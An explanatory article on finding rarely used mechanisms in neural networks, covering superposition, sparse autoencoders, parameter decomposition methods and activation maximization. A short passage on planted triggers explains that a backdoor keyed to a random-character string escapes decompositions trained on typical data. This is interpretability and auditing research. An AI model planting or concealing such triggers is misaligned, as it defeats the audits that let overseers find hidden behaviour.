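# Synthesizing inputs that activate rarely used mechanisms in neural networks

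## What a rarely used mechanism is

A neural network can contain computations that ordinary inputs almost never activate. A language model may have a special response to a combination of topics that appears once in a billion passages, and an image classifier may have a detector for an object that appears in none of its test photographs. Researchers usually study a network's internals by running it on ordinary text or images and recording what happens, so they tend to miss these computations. One remedy is to synthesize inputs that activate them, using numerical optimization, automated search over prompts, or another AI system. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the algorithms that networks learn. Some of it belongs to safety testing, where the concern is harmful behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions.

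A mechanism here is a part of the network's learned computation that does one job and is unnecessary on inputs where that job doesn't arise. A rarely used mechanism affects the output on only a tiny fraction of typical data, meaning a sample of ordinary inputs, usually from the training distribution. Both "part" and "used" need careful definitions.

### Units, features and superposition

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers passing through the layers, called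 activations, change with every input. Each position in a list of activations is called a unit, or neuron.

A unit might compute ReLU(a + b + c − 2), where a is 1 if a text is in Welsh, b is 1 if it is a recipe, c is 1 if it mentions chess, and each is 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 when all three conditions hold. If only two hold, the ReLU's input is 0, and if fewer hold it is negative, so the unit outputs 0 in both cases. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory from the two-condition version, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which computes a logical AND.

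Real units are rarely this simple. Many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for the parts of a network in directions in a layer's activation space rather than in single units. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a layer's activations are approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with m units has room for at most m perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions have to overlap. This is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small trained networks moved towards superposition as their features became sparser, which let them represent more features but caused some interference between them.

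*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two yes-or-no features. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h is then zero, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². At p = 1/1,000, the error occurs once in a million inputs, and the readout still captures 99.9% of the variance of each feature.

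Sharing dimensions therefore causes little error when features are rare, but it can fail when features occur together. Shi and colleagues also place three features in a plane at 120° to one another. With a ReLU readout, each feature alone is recovered exactly, but when all three are equally present their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can tell that input from an empty one. A network that stored Welsh, recipe and chess this way could not compute the conjunction of the three. The three-condition unit requires a layout in which the conditions can still be recovered when they occur together.

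### Dividing a network into parts

If features share units, the network's parts have to be learned. A decomposition is a learned description of a network as many parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input. It can divide either the activations or the weights.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, gets an activation value of the form ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations. The autoencoder multiplies each latent's direction by its value and adds up the results. A penalty during training keeps most values at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million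 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The sparsity has some independent support, though on small models. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) first calibrated their measures on synthetic data with known sparsity. They then found that sums of a few feature directions fitted the activations of several language models clearly better than they fitted control data. This held at every layer of the four models whose later layers they tested.

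Parameter components are parts of a network's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder, Δ. Each subcomponent is the product of two vectors, V and U. It measures how far the incoming activations point along V and writes a proportional amount along U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Subcomponents are sometimes grouped into larger components, and the term parameter component can cover both. Training favours subcomponents that most inputs can do without. For a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the procedure started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with about 10,000 in use, of which an average token position needed 205.

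### Responding and mattering

"Active" can mean that a part of a network responds to the input or that the output would change without it. Bushnaq and colleagues measure both. A piece's response is how strongly the incoming activations point along V, scaled by the length of U. Its causal importance is a second trained network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of whether the output depends on the piece. If the estimate is 0, removing some or all of the piece should leave the output unchanged.

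A unit can respond to an input without affecting later computation if a later step suppresses its effect. Suppose the three-condition unit outputs u, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(u − d), where d is 1 if the text is inside a quotation and 0 otherwise. A quoted Welsh recipe that mentions chess meets all three conditions, so u = 1, but d is also 1 and the later unit outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. If the three-condition unit is deleted, the later unit outputs ReLU(0 − 1), which is also 0. Without the quotation marks, d is 0, and deleting the three-condition unit changes the later unit's output from 1 to 0.

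If removing a mechanism means setting its contribution to zero, a mechanism that doesn't respond to an input can't matter on that input, because its contribution is already zero. Mechanisms therefore matter at most as often as they respond, and usually less often in a network with superposition, where overlapping directions cause many faint responses.

Whether a part matters can also depend on which other parts are removed with it. Two parts may cancel each other's effect on the output, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues require that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, so they count both of these parts as important. By the same rule, if two parts duplicate each other, at least one must count as important, even though removing either one alone changes nothing.

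Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction for features, on a scale of six claims. Showing that some decoder can read a feature from the activations supports only the lowest claim, while showing that an intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway supports the fifth. A latent that activates on a text is therefore evidence that something is present there, but it takes further work to show that the network uses it. Measuring response takes much less compute than measuring use, because one run of the network gives the response of every part.

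### Rarity as a frequency

A mechanism's frequency is defined only relative to a dataset. It is the fraction of inputs in the dataset on which removing the mechanism would change the output by more than a stated tolerance. For language models, it is usually the fraction of token positions instead.

Suppose each of the three conditions holds in one of every 1,000 inputs, independently of the others, and nothing downstream suppresses the unit. A billion inputs would then divide as follows.

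| Conditions that hold | a + b + c − 2 | Unit's output | Expected inputs in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | 997,002,999 |
| One | −1 | 0 | 2,994,003 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 2,997 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each condition is fairly common on its own. A sample of ten million texts would contain about ten thousand in Welsh and about ten that meet any given pair of conditions, but probably none that activate the unit. How often the unit fires depends heavily on whether the conditions are independent. It would fire once in a million inputs if every Welsh recipe mentioned chess, and never on natural text if none did.

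The chance that N independent inputs all miss a mechanism of frequency f is (1 − f)^N, or roughly e^(−fN). Neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so a real sample is more likely to miss the mechanism than this formula implies. Templeton and colleagues called a latent "dead" if it stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens, and 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents in their three dictionaries were dead. They expected better training to reduce the share, which implies that many of these latents were wasted. But a working latent that responds once in a billion tokens would also be called dead 99 times in 100.

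The count also depends on the threshold. The Goodfire decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use if that means an average causal importance above one in a million. Bushnaq and colleagues get between 6,500 and 7,000 when they instead count pieces active at least once per million tokens. Among the most frequently used pieces, two in one attention layer (the kind of layer that moves information between tokens) were causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

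The dataset can also leave out a whole kind of input. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text alone, then found latents that responded both to text about something and to pictures of it. Measuring how often such a latent activates on text misses its responses to pictures.

### Where rare mechanisms come from

The most ordinary source of rarely used mechanisms is rare material in a training set far larger than the samples researchers study. Pythia, a family of open language models, trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained its SAEs, several of them for Pythia models, on activations from five million tokens of Wikipedia text, a sample 60,000 times smaller. An event that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 300 times in Pythia's training but have only about a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in the SAE's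 data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used a larger sample of 500 million tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, but even a sample of that size would more likely than not miss a one-in-a-billion event.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjecture that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, that it learns the most frequently useful ones first, and that each skill requires some threshold number of examples. In their model, the k-th most common skill is useful with probability proportional to k^−(1+α), which is a power law. On an artificial task with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency, small networks did learn the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. On this picture, each rare mechanism is negligible, but together they are a large part of what there is to learn. For Pythia, they estimated α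 at about 0.083 from how quickly error falls with model size. With that value, the millionth skill would be useful on about one sample in 40 million, while all rarer skills together would account for some 30% of samples.

That arithmetic is only as reliable as the conjecture. It treats each prediction as depending on one skill, but Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. They call their evidence from language models tentative. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the conjecture accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also lists explanations of the same trends based on general statistics of the data.

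Rarely used mechanisms can also come from later training stages. After learning to predict text, most language models go through further training on conversations, tasks with rewards, or examples of requests to refuse. The resulting mechanisms may run constantly when people use the model but rarely on a sample of web pages, because web pages seldom resemble the data used in those later stages.

Some mechanisms arise by accident. Training constrains a network's outputs on the training inputs, but the weights also determine its output on every other possible input. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the AND of any two input conditions, provided that few conditions hold at once. The network may not use this AND, but if a later layer happened to compute that weighted sum, the AND would become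 a working mechanism even though no training example called for it.

Someone can plant a rarely used mechanism on purpose by training the network to behave differently when a chosen trigger appears in the input. The choice of trigger determines how often the mechanism is used. For example, a trigger made of twenty random characters will be missing from any natural sample that anyone could collect.

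## Why decompositions trained on typical data miss rare mechanisms

A decomposition is trained on a sample of inputs, so if a mechanism does nothing on that sample, the training provides no evidence that it exists. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published in April 2026, is a good example because it tests its results more severely than earlier methods did. The numbers given above for the 67-million-parameter language model come from a VPD decomposition.

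### What VPD optimizes

VPD has to test its estimates of causal importance. If g is the estimate for a subcomponent at some token position, the procedure multiplies that subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r lies between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, and the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the test can keep the subcomponent, shrink it or delete it. The remainder, Δ, always has an importance of 0. By definition no input needs it, and the subcomponents have to reproduce the network's output whether Δ is there or not.

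Two of the five training losses test this by comparing the masked network's next-token probabilities with the original's. Both use the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The stochastic loss draws r at random, while the adversarial loss adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method on toy models, using only random ablations. These were too lenient a test on language models, because an optimizer could still find combinations of ablations that did far more damage than random ones.

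The strictness rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables, unrelated to how the network works. Such a decomposition would have one component for each training text, with whatever weights reproduce the network's output on that text, and would mark that component unimportant on all other texts. Reconstruction would be perfect with the unimportant components deleted, but it fails when the test can switch them back on in any combination, because they interfere with one another.

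Two more losses keep the description short. The importance penalty sums g^p over all subcomponents and averages the result over positions, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. The frequency penalty adds s·log₂(1 + s) for each subcomponent, where s is its total importance across the batch. A subcomponent that has importance 1 on 1,000 positions and 0 elsewhere contributes about 9,970. Splitting it into two subcomponents that each cover 500 of those positions lowers the total to about 8,970. The penalty therefore favors splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

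The last loss penalizes the squared size of Δ. It is the only one that depends on the weights alone, and it has a very large coefficient. At the end of training, it accounted for about 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6.

The adversary searches over ablations but not over inputs. The text in each batch comes from the training data, and the adversary can vary only how much of each supposedly unimportant piece remains while the network processes that text. Take the unit that fires only for Welsh recipes that mention chess, and suppose its incoming weights have ended up in Δ. On a Welsh recipe that doesn't mention chess, the unit outputs zero whether those weights are intact, halved or deleted. However many steps the adversary takes, it can't find a problem unless the batch includes a text that meets all three conditions.

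### How little a rare mechanism counts

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD for 400,000 steps. Each step used 64 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, for a total of 13.1 billion token positions. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 ended up alive, or in use, meaning their mean causal importance was above one millionth.

Since causal importance can't exceed 1, a subcomponent's mean importance can't exceed the fraction of positions where the network needs it. If the network fully needs a subcomponent on one position in two million, its mean importance is 0.0000005 and it counts as dead, even though the network would have needed it about 6,550 times during the training run. The dead group can therefore include subcomponents the network rarely uses as well as ones it never uses.

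Bushnaq and colleagues say that a sharp drop in mean importance usually separates live subcomponents from dead ones, which suggests that most of the dead ones really are empty. But they recommend averaging over a batch to find the drop, and a batch of their training size would include a one-in-two-million event less than 2% of the time. They also labelled only the 10,000 subcomponents that fired most often, because rarer ones gave too few examples to interpret.

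A shortage of subcomponents doesn't explain the gap. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, and the number in use stayed about the same. They were testing whether extra subcomponents make the method split one mechanism into many, and they didn't. However, they counted only subcomponents that activated at least once per million tokens, so the count would have stayed flat even if some of the extra ones had captured rarer mechanisms.

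The loss provides only weak evidence of a rare mechanism. A language model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in nats. This model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so giving every token equal probability produces a loss of 10.8 nats. Suppose that losing a mechanism raises the loss by 10 nats on every token that depends on it, roughly the difference between near-certainty in the correct token and a uniform guess.

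| How often the network needs the mechanism | Expected uses in 13.1 billion positions | Increase in average loss if it is missing | Counts as alive if learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 positions | 131,000 | 10⁻⁴ nats | Yes |
| Once in 2 million | 6,550 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats | No |
| Once in a billion | 13 | 10⁻⁸ nats | No |
| Once in a trillion | 0.013 | 10⁻¹¹ nats | No |

Missing the one-in-a-billion mechanism adds 10⁻⁸ nats to the average loss, too little to notice next to the decomposition's existing errors. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the original model's loss on held-out text is 2.71. Dropping Δ while keeping every subcomponent whole raises it to 2.72, and keeping only the subcomponents with some causal importance raises it to 2.94. About a million mechanisms of this kind would have to be missing to match the first increase of 0.01 nats, and about 23 million to match the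 second increase of 0.23.

VPD's objective favours including the mechanism. When a subcomponent is important at a single position in a batch, the two penalties for it total about 0.0003, while leaving it out adds several nats of loss at that position. Rarity shrinks both terms by the same factor, so a perfect optimizer with unlimited data would include the mechanism however rare it was. A real training run provides too little signal to learn it. In a batch that contains the one relevant position, its 10 nats are averaged with 32,767 other positions and contribute about 0.0003 nats, compared with final reconstruction losses of 0.24 for random ablations and 0.57 for adversarial ones. Only about 13 of the 400,000 steps would include such a batch.

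Because the penalty on Δ is heavy, most of a rare mechanism's weights probably end up in the subcomponents, but the losses don't keep them together. Suppose a direction a in activation space never occurs in the data, so that a·x = 0 for every activation x. Adding a to a subcomponent's input vector V then leaves its response V·x unchanged on all the data, and a spare subcomponent can subtract the difference so that the sum still matches the original matrix. Both versions have the same losses. On a new input that does contain a, the altered subcomponent responds when it shouldn't, and the mechanism that reads a in the original network is spread over subcomponents that also do other things.

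Bushnaq and colleagues accept a related kind of incompleteness. Circuits that a text doesn't use still add a little noise to the output, and an adversary with enough freedom can choose ablations that make the noise add up. The masked model's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps. They think a better decomposition would resist more steps, but they don't want complete resistance, because it would require listing circuits that matter only for very particular ablations on very particular texts. They usually prefer a shorter description that works in almost all cases. That preference is reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour, but much less so for finding behaviour that someone has hidden.

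Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because their training loss includes squared reconstruction error and is also averaged over tokens. If an autoencoder has no latent for a feature that appears on one token in a billion, and so completely fails to reconstruct the activations on that token, the unexplained share of the variance rises by roughly one part in a billion. By comparison, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. A ReLU latent also receives no gradient from tokens on which its value is zero, so training can't improve a latent's detection of a rare feature until the latent fires on that feature.

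### Training on chosen data

If the data determine what a decomposition contains, changing the data should change the contents. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) decomposed GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, on just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction compared with the whole model. Suppressing the few first-layer subcomponents that responded only to one athlete's name made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on its recall of unrelated facts.

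Christensen and Smith also warn that when such narrow data uses only a small part of the network, training can write new computation into the remaining weights that reproduces the right outputs more efficiently than the network does. The result would be a working circuit that the original model doesn't contain. To discourage this, they replaced random subsets of layers with decomposed versions during training, so that the decomposed layers had to work alongside original ones.

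*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) shows the problem in a toy network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. A decomposition trained on only one of the inputs correctly recovered the row of the first matrix that handles that input, but it gave the other rows arbitrary values because no data passed through them.

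Their remedy, targeted parameter decomposition, trains simultaneously on a target stream, which contains the inputs to explain, and a sample of the model's ordinary training text. On the target stream the method works like VPD: an adversary ablates Δ and the unimportant subcomponents, so the important ones have to account for the output. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on and the subcomponents are randomly ablated. The importance penalty covers both streams but doesn't apply to Δ, so training favors leaving a mechanism in Δ if only ordinary text uses it. The ordinary text also trains the subcomponents not to interfere on inputs where they aren't needed.

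The largest test targeted CSS, the language that controls the layout of web pages. On the same four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, the method found 1,638 subcomponents. It used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and reconstructed the model's outputs on CSS at least as accurately. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the model with only those subcomponents, its KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

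Some subcomponents were very specific. One helped predict units such as "px" after a number, and another responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents made the model's predictions worse on CSS but barely changed them on other languages.

To see what the second stream contributes, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model over two short prompts, once with the targeted method and once with the prompts alone and no Δ. The prompts were the beginnings of the Python lines that import numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd". With the targeted version, they could delete the subcomponents specific to one abbreviation and stop the model producing it, while its predictions on general text barely changed. Removing any subcomponent from the prompts-only version caused heavy side effects on general text, even though that version had also reproduced the model's outputs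 on the prompts.

The method can also miss mechanisms that the network uses on the target data. If two mechanisms do the same job and either is enough, the importance penalty favors keeping one and leaving the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with deliberate duplicates, and the decomposition missed many of them. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Full decompositions also have this weakness, so better data wouldn't recover every missing mechanism.

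### The case for constructed inputs

Targeted decomposition works if somebody already has examples of the behaviour in question. When nobody does, the examples have to come from somewhere else, and the argument for constructing them has five premises:

1. A decomposition learns only what its data use.
2. Typical data leave some mechanisms unused.
3. Search can find inputs that use them.
4. Those inputs use the mechanisms as natural inputs would.
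5. Adding the inputs to the data yields a decomposition that contains the mechanisms.

The evidence for the first premise is good if "learns" means that the decomposition isolates the mechanism as a separate part. The arbitrary rows in the toy network and the side effects of the prompts-only decomposition appeared because the data did not constrain those weights, not because the method was designed to produce them. The CSS result is weaker evidence because the targeted method is designed to leave everything else in Δ.

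The data also affect how finely a decomposition divides the mechanisms it does find. For the two Python prompts, the targeted decomposition of the four-layer model needed 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition activated 1,708 on the same inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute part of the difference to merging, in which training can combine two parts into one if they always respond together and in the same proportion on the target data. A decomposition trained on a handful of inputs may therefore find a mechanism without separating it from others.

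The first premise is too strong if taken literally, though. A part learned from common inputs can cover uncommon ones when the network handles both in the same way, as with the text-trained latents that also responded to pictures. Many rare behaviours may also be unusual combinations of ordinary parts. Many of the 1,638 CSS subcomponents were also active outside CSS, which is why Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't remove the skill by simply deleting them all. A full decomposition could contain nearly every part of a rare behaviour but miss the one that matters for finding it, the part that joins the others, such as the unit that detects Welsh, recipes and chess together.

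Whether the second premise holds depends on where the rare mechanism came from. The four-layer model gives the premise little support for mechanisms learned from ordinary training text. That model was trained on about 52 billion token positions, only four times as many as its decomposition. An event that occurs once in a billion positions would have come up about 52 times in the model's training and 13 times in the decomposition's. The typical data therefore contained the event, but too rarely for it to have much effect.

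The network was also trained on an average loss, and the same mechanism would have improved that average by the same 10⁻⁸ nats. A model with 67 million parameters probably would not have learned it at all. If the network and its decomposition are trained on similar amounts of the same text, anything too rare for one to learn is probably nearly too rare for the other.

The premise becomes more plausible the more the network's training data differ from the data used for the decomposition, for example when the network trains on far more text. For mechanisms learned in later training stages and for planted triggers, the decomposition's data may contain no examples even though the network trained on thousands.

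Collecting more data can close some of these gaps. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on narrow subjects to recover rare concepts that broad training misses. This works when researchers know which subject to collect data on. No one knows how many of a large network's mechanisms are missed by a decomposition trained on typical data, because no one has a complete list of those mechanisms to compare it with.

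## Activation maximization in image networks

The third premise of the argument is that search can find inputs that activate a mechanism that the data don't. This is easiest to try in image networks, because pixels are continuous numbers. Making a pixel slightly brighter changes a unit's activation slightly, and the derivative gives the direction and size of that change. Activation maximization uses these derivatives to construct an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Researchers mostly use these images to show what a unit detects, which they call feature visualization.

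### Following the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to suit the data, but they held the trained weights fixed and adjusted the input. For a unit with activation h(x) on input x, they looked for

x* = argmax h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input, treated as a vector, and ρ is a constant. Without a fixed length, the search could often keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast. The search starts from random pixels and repeats two steps:

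x ← x + η ∂h/∂x, then x ← ρx/‖x‖.

The gradient ∂h/∂x is how fast the activation changes with each pixel, and η sets the size of the change to x. The second step restores the length of x, which Erhan and colleagues set to the average for their dataset.

For a linear unit, h(x) = w·x + b, a formula gives the input of norm ρ that maximizes activation. Since w·x = ‖w‖ρ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the input, the maximum is at θ = 0. This gives x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the unit's weights. Deeper units have no such formula, and gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit in networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12×12 patches of photographs. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20×20 patches, the starts no longer converged on a single pattern.

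They defined activation as the weighted sum of a unit's inputs plus its bias, before the nonlinearity. For a rarely used unit, this choice can determine whether the search works. Suppose the conditions in the three-condition unit, ReLU(a + b + c − 2), can vary continuously between 0 and 1. If all three start at 0.1, the ReLU's input is −1.7 and its output is 0. A small change in any condition leaves the output at 0, so the output's gradient is zero and gradient ascent on it leaves the conditions unchanged. But the gradient of the ReLU's input is 1 for each condition. If each step adds 0.1 to all three, they reach 0.7 after six steps, the ReLU's input becomes 0.1, and the unit fires.

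A random or typical image will almost never activate a rarely used unit, so the search should target the value before the ReLU. The same applies to a sparse autoencoder's latents.

This removes only the last obstacle, because earlier layers compute a, b and c from the pixels and may also contain ReLUs. If c is 0 and has no gradient at the starting image, the ascent can raise only a and b, so the ReLU's input stops at 0 and the unit still outputs 0. The search may need other starting points, or a separate search that activates c first.

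When the ascent works, it needs no example of the right input, whereas random sampling would take about a billion inputs to activate the three-condition unit at the frequencies assumed earlier. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) similarly argues that the space of images is so large that a dataset may lack many of the informative images that would activate a unit.

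### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradient ascent on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, to construct images that maximize the score for a whole class. On such networks, plain gradient ascent usually produces an unrecognizable image. For example, Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static.

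Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large response. CaffeNet takes images of 227×227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. If a linear unit's weight on each number is either 0.01 or −0.01, an image that differs from plain grey by only 0.01 at each number, always in the direction of the weight's sign, gets a response of about 15. If the signs alternate between neighbouring pixels, an ordinary photograph gets a response near zero, because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal and their contributions cancel out. Training on photographs therefore does little to correct such weights, but gradient ascent changes each number in the direction of its weight's sign and so produces a large response.

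Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, offer a similar explanation based on spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, while the gradient often has large high-frequency components. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also point to the network's architecture, because layers that shrink the image by pooling or skipping positions create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

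The noise still solves the problem as stated, because the unit responds to it. But the fourth premise requires the unit to respond for the same reasons as it would to a natural image, and it may not be doing so.

### Constraining the image

Most later methods add a penalty, maximizing h(x) − λR(x), where R is large for unnatural images and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both suppress real edges as well as noise, although a filter that blurs within regions but not across edges reduces this loss. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such penalties and produced more recognizable images than earlier work.

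Another approach requires the unit to keep responding when the image moves. Shifting a checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its own negative, so a linear unit that responded with 15 now responds with −15, and its average response over the two positions is zero. A unit that detects dog faces should still respond to a dog's face after the same shift. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

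They also ran the ascent on the image's Fourier coefficients, which describe it as a sum of waves of different frequencies, after scaling the frequencies to have equal energy. This doesn't change which images are maxima, but it changes which one the ascent reaches and how quickly.

Generator networks impose a much stronger constraint. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator G that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image and is trained to produce realistic images. The search adjusts the code to maximize the unit's activation on G(h), so it can find only images that G can produce. These look far more natural, but it becomes unclear whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator. The generator can still produce some unrealistic images. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the constructed images had swapped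 colours too.

In another case, the constructed images exposed an error. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird. Birds and branches usually appear together, so ordinary photographs would rarely have revealed the mistake.

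Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image, by training it on inputs perturbed to cause errors. This makes small patterns less influential. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) found visualizations of standard networks hard to interpret and mainly showed those from adversarially trained networks. Their standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had an accuracy of 74.0%, compared with 61.2% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training is little help in auditing an existing network, because retraining produces different weights and may not preserve the rare mechanism.

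The penalties and random shifts work poorly on newer architectures such as vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that images constructed for a vision transformer's outputs had, on average, much more high-frequency energy than natural photographs, a difference that did not appear with older networks.

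Their method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude, or strength, from its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. It constructs

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, r is the list of average magnitudes in natural images, and φ is the list of phases. Only the phases change during the search. In effect, the method slides waves of fixed strength until they line up into edges and shapes. Fel and colleagues chose this constraint because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly from phase.

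MACO's images were closer to natural ones on the paper's measures. In a study with 174 participants, people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and chose which copy would activate an output unit more. Those who had first seen MACO images constructed for the unit chose correctly more often than those who had seen images from the method of Olah and colleagues. The accuracy of this second group did not differ significantly from that of people who had seen no constructed images.

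MACO also applies random crops and noise during the search, which made its images more natural but weakened the activation. When Fel and colleagues removed both, the class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, and the images' distance from natural images of the class rose from 618 to 707. They warn that an informative image may need an unnatural frequency spectrum. Regular stripes across a whole image, for example, concentrate their energy in a few frequencies. MACO can't produce them because it keeps every frequency at its average strength, so it would give a poor picture of a unit that detects such stripes.

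### Constraints as assumptions about images

Nguyen and colleagues interpret these methods as ways of sampling from a probability distribution. Suppose p(x) is a prior, the probability of an image before considering the unit, and p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to the unit on that image. Their update rule is

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise.

The first term raises the unit's activation relative to others in its layer, the second makes the image more probable under the prior, and noise of size ε₃ adds variety. Each method corresponds to a different prior.

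| Constraint | What it assumes about images |
|---|---|
| None | All images are equally probable |
| Shrinking the pixel values at each step | Pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution around the mean image |
| Blurring, total variation, random shifts | Images have properties chosen by hand, such as smoothness |
| Generator, with shrinkage of the code | The generator can draw the image from a code of moderate size |
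| Generator, with a learned prior on the code | The code also resembles those of real images |

The first term concerns relative activation because raising one unit can also raise others. An image that maximizes "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. Maximizing the class probability addresses this, but the probability can also rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from the raw scores, and Zhu and Cangelosi chose raw scores for the same reason.

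A realistic prior can be a disadvantage when the mechanism is rarely used. With equal weights on the first two terms and the right amount of noise, the rule samples images in proportion to p(x)p(y|x). Suppose the images that activate a unit have a total prior probability of one in a billion, and p(y|x) is close to 1 for them. If p(y|x) is 10⁻¹² for ordinary images, the rare images get about 1,000 times as much total weight as the ordinary ones. But if p(y|x) is 10⁻⁶ for ordinary images, they get about 1,000 times as much total weight as the rare ones, and the sampler will seldom produce the rare ones.

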